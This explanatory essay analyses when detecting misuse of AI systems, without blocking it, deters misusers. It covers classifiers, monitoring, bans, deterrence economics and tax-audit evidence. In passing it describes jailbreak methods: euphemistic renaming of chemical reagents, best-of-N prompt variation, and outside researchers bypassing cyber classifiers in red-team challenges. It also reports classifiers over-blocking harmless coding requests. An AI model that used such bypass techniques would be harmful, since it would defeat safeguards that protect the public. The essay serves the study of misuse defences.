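# When detection without prevention is enough to deter misuse of AI systems

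## How does detecting misuse differ from preventing it?

A person or an organisation misuses an AI system when they deliberately use it to do something harmful or forbidden. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write scam letters, or an intelligence service might have one look for a way into a foreign ministry's network. In both cases the bad intent lies with the user. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, also uses the user's intent to separate misuse from misalignment, in which the AI system itself knowingly acts against its developer's wishes.

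Most people use the strongest models through a company's servers, such as OpenAI's for ChatGPT or Anthropic's for Claude, so the company can either block a request or respond to it afterward. A preventive control stops harmful help before the user gets it. With a detection-only safeguard, the request succeeds, but the company may notice it later and act against the user. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* makes much the same distinction between purely preventive techniques and "monitoring-based restrictions" such as warnings, reduced access and bans. Neither approach works well on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone can run it unmonitored. Clifford notes that users can often disable such a model's filters by changing a few lines of code.

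### One request, two systems

Suppose a user asks for a working exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer) for a program that many hospitals run.

In a blocking system, the request fails. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such system, built around Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026. The model is trained to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, also check the exchange as it happens and can stop the model from answering. If a classifier flags the hospital request, a weaker model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Blocking the request this way doesn't require anyone at the company to know who the user is.

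In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain how such a check can run in real time. Their classifiers guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that uses the model's internal activity and needs very little compute screens every exchange, then passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier that needs more. The classifiers score the answer as the model writes it, together with the question. Scoring them together matters because earlier attackers had told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look innocent by itself.

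When a system only monitors for misuse, a user who asks for an exploit gets it unless the model itself refuses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had no classifiers that blocked cyber requests. In announcing its safeguards, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues instead described a new layer of detection. It uses probes that measure activity inside the model as it writes and detect signs of cyber misuse. They said real-time blocking might follow.

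OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with users who plan violence, gives the clearest account of what happens after a flag. Automated tools flag an account or a conversation. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange in context, along with any earlier pattern of behaviour, and either dismisses the case, escalates it or finds an offence that merits a ban. A ban can cover the user's other accounts, and the company tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. If the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. If the hospital request went through this procedure, the user would already have the exploit while the review was under way.

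### The tools on each side

Developers have four main preventive controls. Two of them, refusal training and real-time classifiers, appear in the Fable 5 example and have to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The other two limit who gets access to the model.

Vetted access means giving riskier capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organisation submits its details, a description of its security work and an attestation about its own security controls. If Anthropic approves, the organisation faces fewer blocks, at one of three levels of access. Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw that access. With some exemptions, the organisation must also let Anthropic retain data to monitor for misuse, so the programme combines screening before access with detection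 afterwards.

The bluntest control is to withhold a model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Two months later, it released Fable 5 to the public and reserved Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards, for that group.

Detection-only safeguards need a log of interactions to review later. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service uses both prevention and detection. Its real-time filters keep no prompts or answers, while its abuse monitoring may capture samples for a human to examine. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) points out that monitoring classifiers, which analyse interactions offline, can outperform real-time ones because they can use more computing power when no user is waiting. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes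 another technique, hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together to find accounts whose conduct looks wrong only in aggregate. Human investigators take the worst cases and compare them with outside evidence, such as posts on hacker forums.

Real services combine detection and prevention. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes sorting cyber requests into those to allow, monitor or block. So "detection-only" is best understood as a choice about one kind of request. A company can block questions about nerve agents but only monitor for scam letters in the same product.

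### Deterrence and incapacitation

Deterrence discourages people from an act by shaping what they expect to happen if they try it. Deterrence by punishment works by threatening a penalty afterwards. Deterrence by denial works by making the act unlikely to succeed, so that trying seems a waste of effort. A detection-only safeguard can deter only by punishment, since it lets the request succeed. Blocking deters by denial, and it also keeps people who try anyway from getting what they asked for.

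Prevention does not have to be perfect to obstruct misuse. In a public challenge described in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, participants tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a guarded model. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got through all eight, taking an estimated 50 hours on average. Cunningham and colleagues subjected a later system to more than 1,700 hours of attacks, and no single technique produced answers to all eight of their target questions in the detail an unguarded model would give. Because the participants in both tests had set out to break the system, these figures measure how well the safeguards obstructed them, not how many people with a harmful purpose would hear of the difficulty and decide not to try.

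Incapacitation takes away a person's means of repeating the act, whatever that person or anyone else expects. Most bans are primarily a form of incapacitation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* states their purpose as "to cut off access to Claude". Suppose a company bans ten of a hundred equally active fraudsters on its service. If the other ninety never hear about it, misuse falls by a tenth at most. It falls by less if some of the ten return under new names or move their misuse to a less watched model, provider or method, which is called displacement. A ban deters only when people who still have their accounts know they could be banned and would mind losing access.

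### Four things the threat of punishment needs

A detection-only safeguard deters misuse only if the company notices the act, someone traces it to a person, a sanction follows, and would-be misusers know all this beforehand. A failure at any point weakens or removes the threat.

The detection probability is the chance that the company notices an act of misuse. It depends heavily on how much of a user's activity the company can see at once. To explain why it keeps logs for its most capable models, Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets through. Any single variation may look like clumsy typing. Espionage and data extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests.

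Attribution means tracing an act beyond an account to the person or organisation responsible. Anthropic's investigators attempt it "where the evidence allows", which suggests that the evidence often does not. A company may know little about its users. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Governments can get some of the missing information through legal process. In the second half of 2025 OpenAI received 224 government requests for data such as an account user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history, and it disclosed data in response to 146 of them. Under a policy that took effect in January 2026, OpenAI gives governments user data only through valid legal process or in an emergency that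 threatens death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025). Account details obtained by subpoena lead to a person only if they are true.

A sanction is any penalty imposed on someone who is caught, from a lost account to a prison sentence. Companies can impose the lighter sanctions themselves. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, restricted access and termination, with the choice depending partly on severity and past violations. Fines and prison sentences require a court. Some people are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay for the harm they cause or no available punishment is adequate to it.

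The last requirement, that users expect to be caught and punished, is the easiest to overlook. A company could catch and punish many users and still deter almost nobody if the punishments came as a surprise. OpenAI first disclosed in the middle of a long post on mental health that it might refer users who threatened others to the police, as Al-Sibai reported for the technology site Futurism. Its 2026 post is much more explicit. But fraudsters probably don't read company blogs closely, and a published policy deters only people who hear of it and believe it.

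Blocking can stop misuse without identifying or punishing the user, and without any publicity. But it requires a correct judgement within seconds, based on what the user has typed so far, and its drawbacks come from this requirement.

### The price of blocking

Classifiers miss things, and users can trick them. To compensate, Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to trigger even on requests that are probably harmless. It calls this over-blocking a "safety margin", and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, though for the time being they also covered most requests about biology and chemistry. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the cyber safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops their technique in over 99% of cases, but conceded that it also flags more harmless requests during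 ordinary coding and debugging. Users had already made similar complaints about an earlier model, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*.

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" between preventing misuse and allowing legitimate use. They describe misuse as a chain in which a person gains a capability, the capability does harm, and consequences follow for the wrongdoer and the victims. They argue that the earlier a measure acts on this chain, the more legitimate use it tends to hinder, so they recommend that developers rely on the later stages where possible. They think restricting the capability itself is most warranted when the harm is especially large, when other measures do little by themselves, or when the restriction can be narrowly targeted.

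The trade-off varies by subject, and for weapons of mass destruction it has become slight. An earlier version of the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues worked on refused 0.38% of real traffic, while the new version flagged 0.05%. The new version also needs much less computing power. A developer can now block this material with little disruption to other users, so the case for only detecting it is weak.

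Preventing misuse is harder in cybersecurity, and better engineering will solve only part of the problem. Attackers write exploits, raise their own privileges on a network and move from machine to machine, but so do the professionals whom companies hire to test their defences. In its July 2026 account of the Fable 5 safeguards, Anthropic says that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorization. Anthropic reports that the classifiers on the later Fable 5.1 produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still stop some harmless work. But if two users type the same sentence and only one has a signed contract, no classifier can tell them apart from that sentence alone. The developer then has to obstruct both, allow both or find out more.

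Detection is attractive mainly because it reveals more about what a user is doing. The user who asked for the hospital exploit may go on to ask for help with a report to the software's maker, or may ask which hospitals pay ransoms fastest. A filter that sees only the first request can't judge intent the way a reviewer who sees the whole week can. OpenAI makes the same point about violence, where a single message can seem harmless even though the pattern is alarming. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff quoted in The Stack, said that anomalous activity is "much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour". Mistakes at the early stages of detection also do less harm. A false flag that a reviewer dismisses never interrupts the user's work, while a false block interrupts it at once and a mistaken ban is worse than either.

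Detection also reduces users' privacy. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30 days' retention of all traffic on the model, including traffic from business customers for whom it had previously stored nothing. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms found they could not adopt the model on those terms. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months later, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. It has since been preparing a system in which eligible customers keep the logs on infrastructure they control and Anthropic's automated monitoring runs there.

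## When should the risk of being caught change someone's mind?

Economists usually answer this question by comparing what an offender stands to gain and lose. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources another way. In his view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose. He meant the theory to cover all kinds of violations, including white-collar crime and traffic offences, and other economists later adapted it to tax evasion. The same reasoning applies to AI misuse with little change.

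### Becker's condition

Let b be the gain from an act of misuse, s the cost of the sanction to the person who suffers it, and p the chance that the sanction follows. With probability p the misuser ends up with b − s, and with probability 1 − p the misuser ends up with b. The average outcome is

p(b − s) + (1 − p)b = b − p·s.

A risk-neutral person cares only about this average. If the alternative to misuse is worth nothing, they go ahead when the average is above zero. The threat therefore deters them when the gain is smaller than the expected sanction, or **b < p·s**.

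The formula assumes that the misuser keeps the gain even after punishment. This fits many kinds of AI misuse, since nobody can take back an exploit once the user has copied it. Where the authorities can recover the gain, as with money in a frozen bank account, the condition becomes b < p(b + s). When p is small, the two conditions give nearly the same threshold. For example, a 5% chance of a $60,000 sanction deters misuse that would gain less than $3,000 if the misuser keeps the gain when caught, or less than about $3,160 if the misuser loses it.

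The sanction s is a sum of money only when it is a fine. Becker measures a prison sentence by adding the earnings the prisoner forgoes to the value the prisoner places on lost freedom, so the same sentence is a larger sanction for someone who could earn more outside. The size of the sanction also varies from person to person when it is the loss of a job or an account.

To punish misuse, someone must notice it, trace it to the person responsible and impose a sanction. The chance of punishment, p, is the product of the chances of these three steps, so if one of them is close to zero, p is too, even if the other two are high.

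### An employee and a fraudster

Two invented cases show how much this matters. In the first, an employee uses the company's AI system to copy and sort a client list, which a competitor will buy for $2,000. Dismissal would cost the employee $60,000 in lost earnings. The employer notices only one such act in ten, but every employee logs in under their own name. In the second, a fraudster uses a false name and a prepaid card to get a chatbot to write scam letters that bring in $2,000. A conviction would also cost the fraudster $60,000. Scam letters are easy to recognise, so the chatbot's provider notices half of them.

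| | Employee | Anonymous fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company notices | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Chance that someone then identifies the person | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Chance that a sanction then follows | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of punishment, p | 0.076 | 0.002 |
| Expected sanction, p × $60,000 | $4,560 | $120 |
| Gain | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Does the threat deter? | Yes | No |

The provider notices the fraudster five times as often as the employer notices the employee, yet the fraudster's expected sanction is 38 times smaller. Even if the provider noticed every scam letter, the expected sanction would only rise from $120 to $240, which is too little to deter the fraudster. At the existing detection rate, the sanction would have to be equivalent to $1 million, or investigators would have to identify one fraudster in three instead of one in fifty. The employer's detection rate could fall to about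 4.4% before the theft became worth the risk.

The fraudster's case leaves out the loss of the account, a sanction that doesn't require identifying the user. If replacing the account takes $50 worth of money and trouble, a ban adds 0.5 × $50 = $25 to the expected sanction. That is far too little to deter the fraudster, but it might deter someone who stood to gain $10.

### One request or a hundred

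Even a low detection rate can add up to a high risk of being caught when misuse takes many sessions. Suppose the company has a 2% chance of noticing misuse in any one session, and the sessions are independent. The chance of getting through 100 sessions unnoticed is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the company has about an 87% chance of noticing at some point. A misuser who needs only a single request faces just the 2% risk.

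The number of sessions determines whether the employee is deterred. At a 2% detection rate, the expected sanction for a single session is $912, so selling the client list for $2,000 is worth it. If the same job takes three sessions, the expected sanction rises to about $2,700, and at 100 sessions it is nearly $40,000. The same increase barely affects the fraudster. Even with an 87% chance of being noticed, the fraudster's expected sanction is only $208, because being noticed rarely leads to being identified.

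The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the whole gain comes at the end, as it might for an intruder who needs weeks of work before there is anything to steal. If each session brings its own gain, the misuser can weigh that gain against the session's risk and then repeat the choice, so a long series is no less attractive than its first session. The second assumption is that the chance of being caught in one session is independent of the others. A detector that can't recognise a certain trick will probably miss it every time, which makes the cumulative risk lower than 87%. Reviewing many sessions together can make it higher.

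### When the company chooses how much to check

So far p has been a fixed number, but a company decides how much to check based on how much misuse it expects to find. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, called ignoring this the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". Unlike the chance of rain, a driver's chance of being caught speeding depends on police officers who make their own plans.

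Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) sets out a simple version in which an inspector decides whether to check and a possible offender decides whether to offend, both at the same time. Applied to AI misuse, the inspector is the company, which bears a cost k for each check and gains r from catching a misuser. A check always finds misuse and leads to the sanction. The sanction exceeds the misuser's gain (s > b), and a catch is worth more than a check costs (r > k).

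| | Company checks | Company does not check |
|---|---|---|
| User misuses the system | User: b − s; company: r − k | User: b; company: 0 |
| User complies | User: 0; company: −k | User: 0; company: 0 |

No pair of fixed choices by the company and its users is stable. If the company always checks, users comply, and the company pays for checks that find nothing. If it then stops checking, users start to misuse the system, and checking becomes worthwhile again. In the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, the company checks some of the time and users misuse the system some of the time, at rates where neither side can do better by changing.

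If the company checks a share c of users, misuse brings a user b − c·s on average, which is zero when c = b/s. If a share v of users misuse the system, a check brings the company v·r − k on average, which is zero when v = k/r. Each side's behaviour therefore depends only on the other side's payoffs.

With the same $2,000 gain and $60,000 sanction, if a check costs $50 and a catch is worth $1,000, the company checks 3.3% of users and 5% of users misuse the system. If the sanction doubles to $120,000, the company needs only half as many checks to keep users indifferent, so it checks 1.7% of them. Misuse stays at 5%, so the only benefit of the heavier penalty is a smaller monitoring budget.

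Misuse falls in this game only if the company's own incentives change. If a check cost $10 instead of $50, the misuse rate would settle at 1%. Cheap screening, which Cunningham and colleagues achieved by reading a model's internal activity, might therefore reduce misuse more than a longer prison sentence would. A law that made missed misuse expensive for the company might do the same, because it would raise r.

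The game applies only when the sanction exceeds the gain, which is not the case for the anonymous fraudster. Even checking every session would produce an expected sanction of only $240, so the fraudster carries on at any checking rate.

Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that Tsebelis's argument against the usefulness of penalties "holds in some cases but not in others". It depends heavily on the assumption that both sides move at once. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) still starts from the observation that neither the penalty nor the gain affects the equilibrium crime rate, and uses evolutionary game theory to try to resolve this paradox. The same tension appears in machine learning. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that stronger penalties for a model in training also weaken the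 incentive to audit it.

### Promising to check

The result changes if the company can commit to a checking rate in advance. Suppose it commits to checking slightly more than 3.3% of users, and everyone believes it. Misuse now loses money on average, so risk-neutral users comply. The company does almost exactly as much checking as before, but misuse falls from 5% to zero. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and *Inspection games*, a survey of the field by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), treats it as a natural part of the subject.

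Heavier penalties become useful again too. With a $120,000 sanction, a promise to check slightly more than 1.7% of users is enough.

Once the promise to check persuades users to comply, each check costs $50 and catches nobody, so the company would save money by quietly stopping. Users who foresee this won't believe the promise in the first place. To make the promise credible, the company therefore needs both a published policy and a reason to keep checking when the checks look like a waste.

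*Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that reputation can give an inspector a reason to keep inspecting. It models an inspector and a firm that deal with each other indefinitely. The firm's effort affects its compliance with a delay, and lapses tend to last, so occasional inspections can find them. If the inspector skips a scheduled visit, the firm concludes that nobody is watching and stops making an effort. The inspector keeps inspecting to avoid this, and full compliance is possible without any formal commitment.

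In the best equilibrium, inspections are entirely predictable. Random visits would cost less for the same effect if the inspector could commit to making them. But when visits are random, the firm can't tell whether the inspector has stopped working or the firm just hasn't been picked yet. Similarly, if an AI company says it reviews 3% of sessions at random, a user who has never had a warning learns almost nothing about whether it does.

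Wagner and Knoepfle suggest two remedies that institutions already use. One body can plan the inspections while another carries them out, and inspectors can draw samples at random and keep records that the public can verify. An AI company could let an outside auditor set the review rate and publish the number of reviews. Their model fits AI misuse imperfectly, because a harmful request is over in seconds while a badly maintained safety system stays bad until someone repairs it. Logs reduce this difference. If the company keeps them for 30 days, a check at the end of the month can still find a request from the beginning.

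A company with few reviewers also has to decide when to use them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) examines an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. If getting caught ends the game but brings no further penalty, the inspector's best plan is to make every possible set of inspection dates equally likely. With 10 inspections for 100 days, each day has a 10% chance of being inspected. This plan doesn't depend on how many violations the other side intends, or on whether any took place on days without an inspection, which a company usually doesn't know.

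*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) extends the idea to many kinds of cheating at once. It models people who may lie about themselves to obtain a larger payment, such as a welfare benefit. The auditor announces how often it will check each kind of claim, and the claimants then respond. The auditor plans for whichever stable response is worst for it. As in Becker's calculation, a false claim brings the claimant the payment minus the audit rate times the penalty.

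Nearly optimal audit rates make the tempting lies about equally unattractive, so the auditor checks claims more often when they pay more relative to their penalty. Suppose misusing an AI system carries a $60,000 sanction, whether the scheme earns $2,000 or $600. To deter both, the AI company needs to catch just over 3.3% of the larger schemes and just over 1% of the smaller ones. If it spread its effort evenly and caught 2% of each, it would check the small schemes about twice as much as necessary and fail to deter the large ones.

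Das and colleagues also prove that, with commitment, a higher penalty or cheaper audits can only help the auditor. Tsebelis found the reverse for penalties without commitment. Under Das and colleagues' assumptions, including that no single claimant can shift the overall pattern of claims, the auditor gains nothing by adjusting audit rates after seeing that pattern. In some cases no exactly optimal policy exists, because a claimant who is indifferent between lying and telling the truth may lie. The auditor must therefore stay slightly above the break-even rate, and a smaller margin would always require less auditing.

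Committing to an enforcement plan also prevents a company from reacting to what users do. *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) compares an enforcer who moves first by committing to a plan with one who waits and matches enforcement to the violations that occur. Committing is sometimes worse for the enforcer, depending on how strongly each side responds to the other.

### What people do in the laboratory

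*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced an experimental design for testing the prediction that heavier penalties reduce inspection but not crime. Rauhut and Junker then ran the test on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Half of them could steal 5 points at a time from one another. The other half could pay 5 points to inspect a possible thief and received 10 points for catching one. The penalty was 6 points in half of the 30 rounds and 25 points in the rest. Some groups had the low penalty first and others the high one.

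Perfectly strategic players would have stolen 50% of the time under both penalties, and inspections would have fallen from 83% under the low penalty to 20% under the high one. In practice, theft and inspections both fell when the penalty rose. In groups that began with the low penalty, theft typically dropped from 54–66% of opportunities to 33–46%, and inspections from 48–56% to 31–40%. In groups that began with the high penalty, theft was 44–52% under that penalty and 64–72% under the low one.

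The inspectors did check less when penalties were high, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts, and the thieves responded to the penalty itself. Rauhut and Junker's computer simulations came closest to these patterns when about half the weight in each simulated player's decision was random. They conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully strategic. This is mildly encouraging for AI companies, because heavier sanctions probably reduce misuse somewhat, even where nobody has made a binding promise to check.

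Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, found an even larger departure from the inspection game. In their experiment with 675 people, one player in each group of three could take money meant for the German Red Cross. Another player, the enforcer, chose the probability that the theft would be detected, at a cost that rose with the probability. Enforcers chose more detection rather than less at higher penalties when a participant had deliberately set the penalty, but not when a computer had drawn it at random. They may have taken a severe penalty chosen by a person as a sign that the offence was worth taking seriously.

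Checking known offenders more often is another way to get more deterrence from a small budget, and AI companies do something like it when they take past violations into account. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) used participants' records to move them between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. In theory, the threat of moving to the stricter group should keep people honest even when inspections are rare. Compliance responded less sharply than the theory implied, and limited rationality again explained the difference.

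### Most alarms are false

Real detectors make mistakes, unlike the checks in the inspection game, which are always right. Because misuse is rare, most alarms are false even when the detector is good.

If a service has a million accounts and 100 belong to misusers, a detector that flags 90% of misusers and 0.1% of innocent users will produce 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. Only about 8% of the flags will be right. If 10,000 of the accounts belonged to misusers, about 90% of the same detector's flags would be right. For 90% of flags to be right with only 100 misusers, the detector would have to flag no more than about one innocent user in 100,000.

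A company that banned every flagged account would therefore punish 11 innocent users for each misuser. If human reviewers then confirm 90% of the real cases and clear 95% of the innocent users, 81 misusers and 50 innocent users remain, so 62% of those punished are misusers. That may be accurate enough for a warning or a temporary restriction, but it is a poor basis for dismissing someone or calling the police. Severe sanctions would deter most, but they require better evidence. Each further test lets some real misusers go, so a company can impose these sanctions least often.

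Repeated use also raises an innocent user's risk of being flagged. If the 0.1% error rate applies to each session instead of each account, and the errors are independent, a harmless user has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag over 100 sessions. On a service with a million users, that is about 95,000 people. False punishment also weakens deterrence, which depends on the difference between the expected sanction for misuse and the expected sanction for proper use. People who think they may lose their accounts even if they follow the rules have less reason to follow them.

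Still, flags make checking affordable. Only one account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, so at $50 a review, checking accounts at random would cost $500,000 for each misuser found. Checking only flagged accounts costs about $600 for each one. If catching a misuser is worth $1,000 to the company, reviewing flagged accounts pays for itself as long as more than 5% of them belong to misusers.

The commitment problem returns if the reviews succeed in deterring misuse, because a smaller share of flags is then correct. Suppose half of the misusers give up. The detector now produces 45 correct flags and still about 1,000 false ones, so only 4.3% are correct, and a company that considers only the value of each catch would stop reviewing. Anything that cuts false alarms, such as a better classifier, makes it easier for a company to keep checking after misuse has become rare.

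### Attitudes to risk

Few people are exactly risk-neutral. A 7.6% chance of losing $60,000 and a 76% chance of losing $6,000 have the same expected cost of $4,560. Someone who dislikes risk will fear the small chance of the large loss more, while someone who enjoys risk, or doesn't think much about unlikely disasters, will fear the smaller but more likely loss more.

Becker concluded from this that if offenders are neutral or averse to risk, the cheapest way to deter them is to catch very few and punish those few very severely. This is because catching people costs money, while a fine only moves it from one person to another. But judges had long observed that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, which in Becker's framework means that they like risk. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, also judge the evidence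 that certainty of punishment deters crime to be much stronger than the evidence that severity does.

The worst an AI company can do to a user by itself is close their account and report them, so it can't make up for a low chance of punishment by raising the penalty. Raising a financial penalty also stops adding deterrence once it exceeds what the person has. Someone with $5,000 can lose only $5,000, even if the penalty is $1 million.

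### Displacement

The condition b < p·s compares misuse with doing nothing. A misuser may have other options, and Becker allowed for this by making the number of offences depend on the risks of competing offences and on what people can earn legally.

Suppose a fraudster would make $2,000 using the watched model and $1,500 using a weaker open-weight model. The fraudster leaves the watched service as soon as its expected sanction exceeds $500, long before the sanction is large enough to make fraud unprofitable. The provider sees scam letters disappear from its logs and may conclude that its monitoring works. Its own service does have less fraud, but the victims have gained little, because the fraudster can continue with the other model and fraud is at most a quarter less profitable than before.

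The gap between the two models therefore limits what one company's detection can achieve. If the open-weight model can't do the job at all, the misuser has no alternative, and the simple condition applies again. If it does the job equally well, any noticeable risk of punishment moves the misuse to the open-weight model without reducing it.

### Mistaken beliefs

Deterrence depends on what the misuser believes p to be. If the employee with the client list thinks the employer notices one act in a hundred, when it actually notices one in ten, the employee estimates the expected sanction at $456 and goes ahead with a theft that has an expected loss. Errors can also help the company. A fraudster who wrongly believes that investigators identify half of the people they look for would estimate the expected sanction at $3,000 and give up.

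Friehe and colleagues measured beliefs about the chance of detection directly. Participants who could steal knew the penalty but not the chance of detection, much as an AI user may know that a company bans people without knowing how closely it watches. Before deciding whether to steal, each guessed which of five detection rates the enforcer had chosen, and was paid for a correct guess. Only about a third guessed correctly, compared with the fifth expected by chance.

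On average, participants' guesses about the chance of detection did not change with the penalty, even in the groups where enforcers checked more at higher penalties. About a third of participants expected more detection when penalties were higher, another third expected less, and the rest saw no connection or no clear pattern. Higher penalties reduced theft, but only through the penalty itself. Participants did not factor in the extra checking because nobody had told them about it.

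## What do tax audits show about detection risk?

Tax is a good subject for testing the economics of deterrence on real people, because tax authorities sometimes choose at random whom to audit or warn. Allingham and Sandmo adapted Becker's theory to tax evasion in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer decides how much income to report, knowing that they may be audited and will be penalized if caught underreporting.

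Becker's condition for a gain that the authorities can take back applies here. If hiding some income saves a taxpayer $1 in tax, and being caught means paying that dollar plus a penalty of θ dollars, a risk-neutral taxpayer hides the income when

p(1 + θ) < 1,

where p is the detection probability. The Danish tax agency, SKAT, audits about 4.2% of individual returns. Even if its audits always found everything, the penalty would have to be almost 23 times the evaded tax to make evasion unattractive. Actual penalties are far lower. SKAT's examiners rarely impose fines, because they find it hard to tell attempted fraud from honest mistakes, so many people who are caught only pay what they already owed.

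By this reasoning nearly everyone should cheat, yet most people in rich countries pay most of their tax. In a 1998 survey of the field, Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein called this the most significant gap between the economic model and actual behaviour. Many researchers concluded that guilt, patriotism or social norms keep people honest. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2010), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues tested a simpler explanation. Employers, banks and pension funds report most people's income directly to the government, so most people have little chance of cheating successfully even if they want to.

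### The Danish experiment

SKAT ran the experiment on 25,020 employees, a group that included pensioners and the unemployed, and 17,764 self-employed people. It randomly chose half of the taxpayers for a thorough audit of the returns they filed in 2007. It did not audit the other half, even when a return would normally have attracted an examiner's attention. Nobody knew about the audits when filing, and SKAT did not tell the people it audited that they were part of a study. The audits took up 21% of SKAT's auditing resources that year.

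The auditors found that people had evaded tax on about 1.8% of their total net income. The rate was 0.3% for income that a third party had reported and 37% for income that taxpayers reported themselves. Self-reported income made up about 5% of the total but accounted for 87% of the evasion they detected.

The 37% figure is high because it measures evasion against net self-reported income, a small total since losses and deductions nearly cancel out earnings. If only positive income is counted, the evasion rates are 15.8% for self-reported income and 0.2% for income reported by third parties. Auditors can't find everything, and they are most likely to miss income that leaves no record, so the true gap may be wider than the measured one. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), the published version of the study, describes evasion as "close to zero" on third-party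 income and "substantial" on self-reported income.

Self-employed people evaded tax on 11.6% of their self-reported business income, but on only 0.9% of the income that a third party also reported, for example when a firm hires a contractor and tells the government what it paid. Both figures come from the same group, so the gap is probably not just a result of people with self-reported income being less honest than others.

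Kleven and colleagues found that personal characteristics did little to predict whose return an auditor would correct. Sex, age, marital status, church membership, home ownership and similar facts accounted for about 2% of the variation between people, while the presence and size of self-reported income, together with SKAT's computer-generated warning flags, accounted for about 17%. The researchers did not assign third-party reporting at random, so other differences between self-reported and third-party-reported income may explain part of the gap in evasion, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

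The Danish data allow a comparison between prevention and detection alone. Employers withhold tax from wages before paying workers, which comes close to a preventive control. For some other income, such as dividends, a third party reports the payment but does not withhold tax, so the taxpayer could still try to keep it. Evasion was 0.2% where third parties both reported the income and withheld the tax, and 2.1% where they only reported it. Withholding may have helped somewhat, but evasion was already low with detection alone.

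### Why the audit rate is misleading

The 4.2% audit rate greatly understates the risk of detection for most income. SKAT's computers compare returns with reports from employers and banks, and flag any mismatch even if no examiner audits the return. The chance of detection is therefore close to 100% for a hidden salary and very low for a hidden cash payment that no third party reports.

Suppose a Danish taxpayer earns the equivalent of $95,000 in wages and $5,000 in cash, and pays 40% tax on both. Hiding the cash saves $2,000, with perhaps a 4% chance of discovery. Hiding $1,000 of wages as well saves another $400, but the mismatch with the employer's report is almost certain to prompt an audit. In Kleven and colleagues' model, an audit finds everything or nothing, so the taxpayer would also lose the $2,000 saved on the cash. A dishonest taxpayer would therefore do best to hide only the cash.

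Kleven and colleagues express this by adding a term to the earlier condition. Let ε be the percentage by which the detection probability rises when the taxpayer hides 1% more income. The taxpayer stops hiding income at the point where

p(1 + θ)(1 + ε) = 1.

In the simplest model, the probability of detection is the same however much a taxpayer hides, so evasion pays whenever that probability and the penalty are low. With third-party reporting, the probability rises sharply once the taxpayer has hidden all their cash income and starts hiding wages. If the probability is 4.2% and there is no penalty, the taxpayer stops when increasing the hidden amount by 1% would raise the probability by about 23%, from 4.2% to about 5.2%, and the rise between cash and wages is much steeper than that.

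This also explains why a tax authority that deters well can have a low detection rate. People don't attempt the kinds of evasion it would certainly notice, so the evasion that remains is the kind it rarely finds. An AI company could misread a low detection rate of its own. If its reviewers catch only a small share of the misuse that still occurs, its monitoring may be weak, or it may already have deterred the misuse that was easy to detect.

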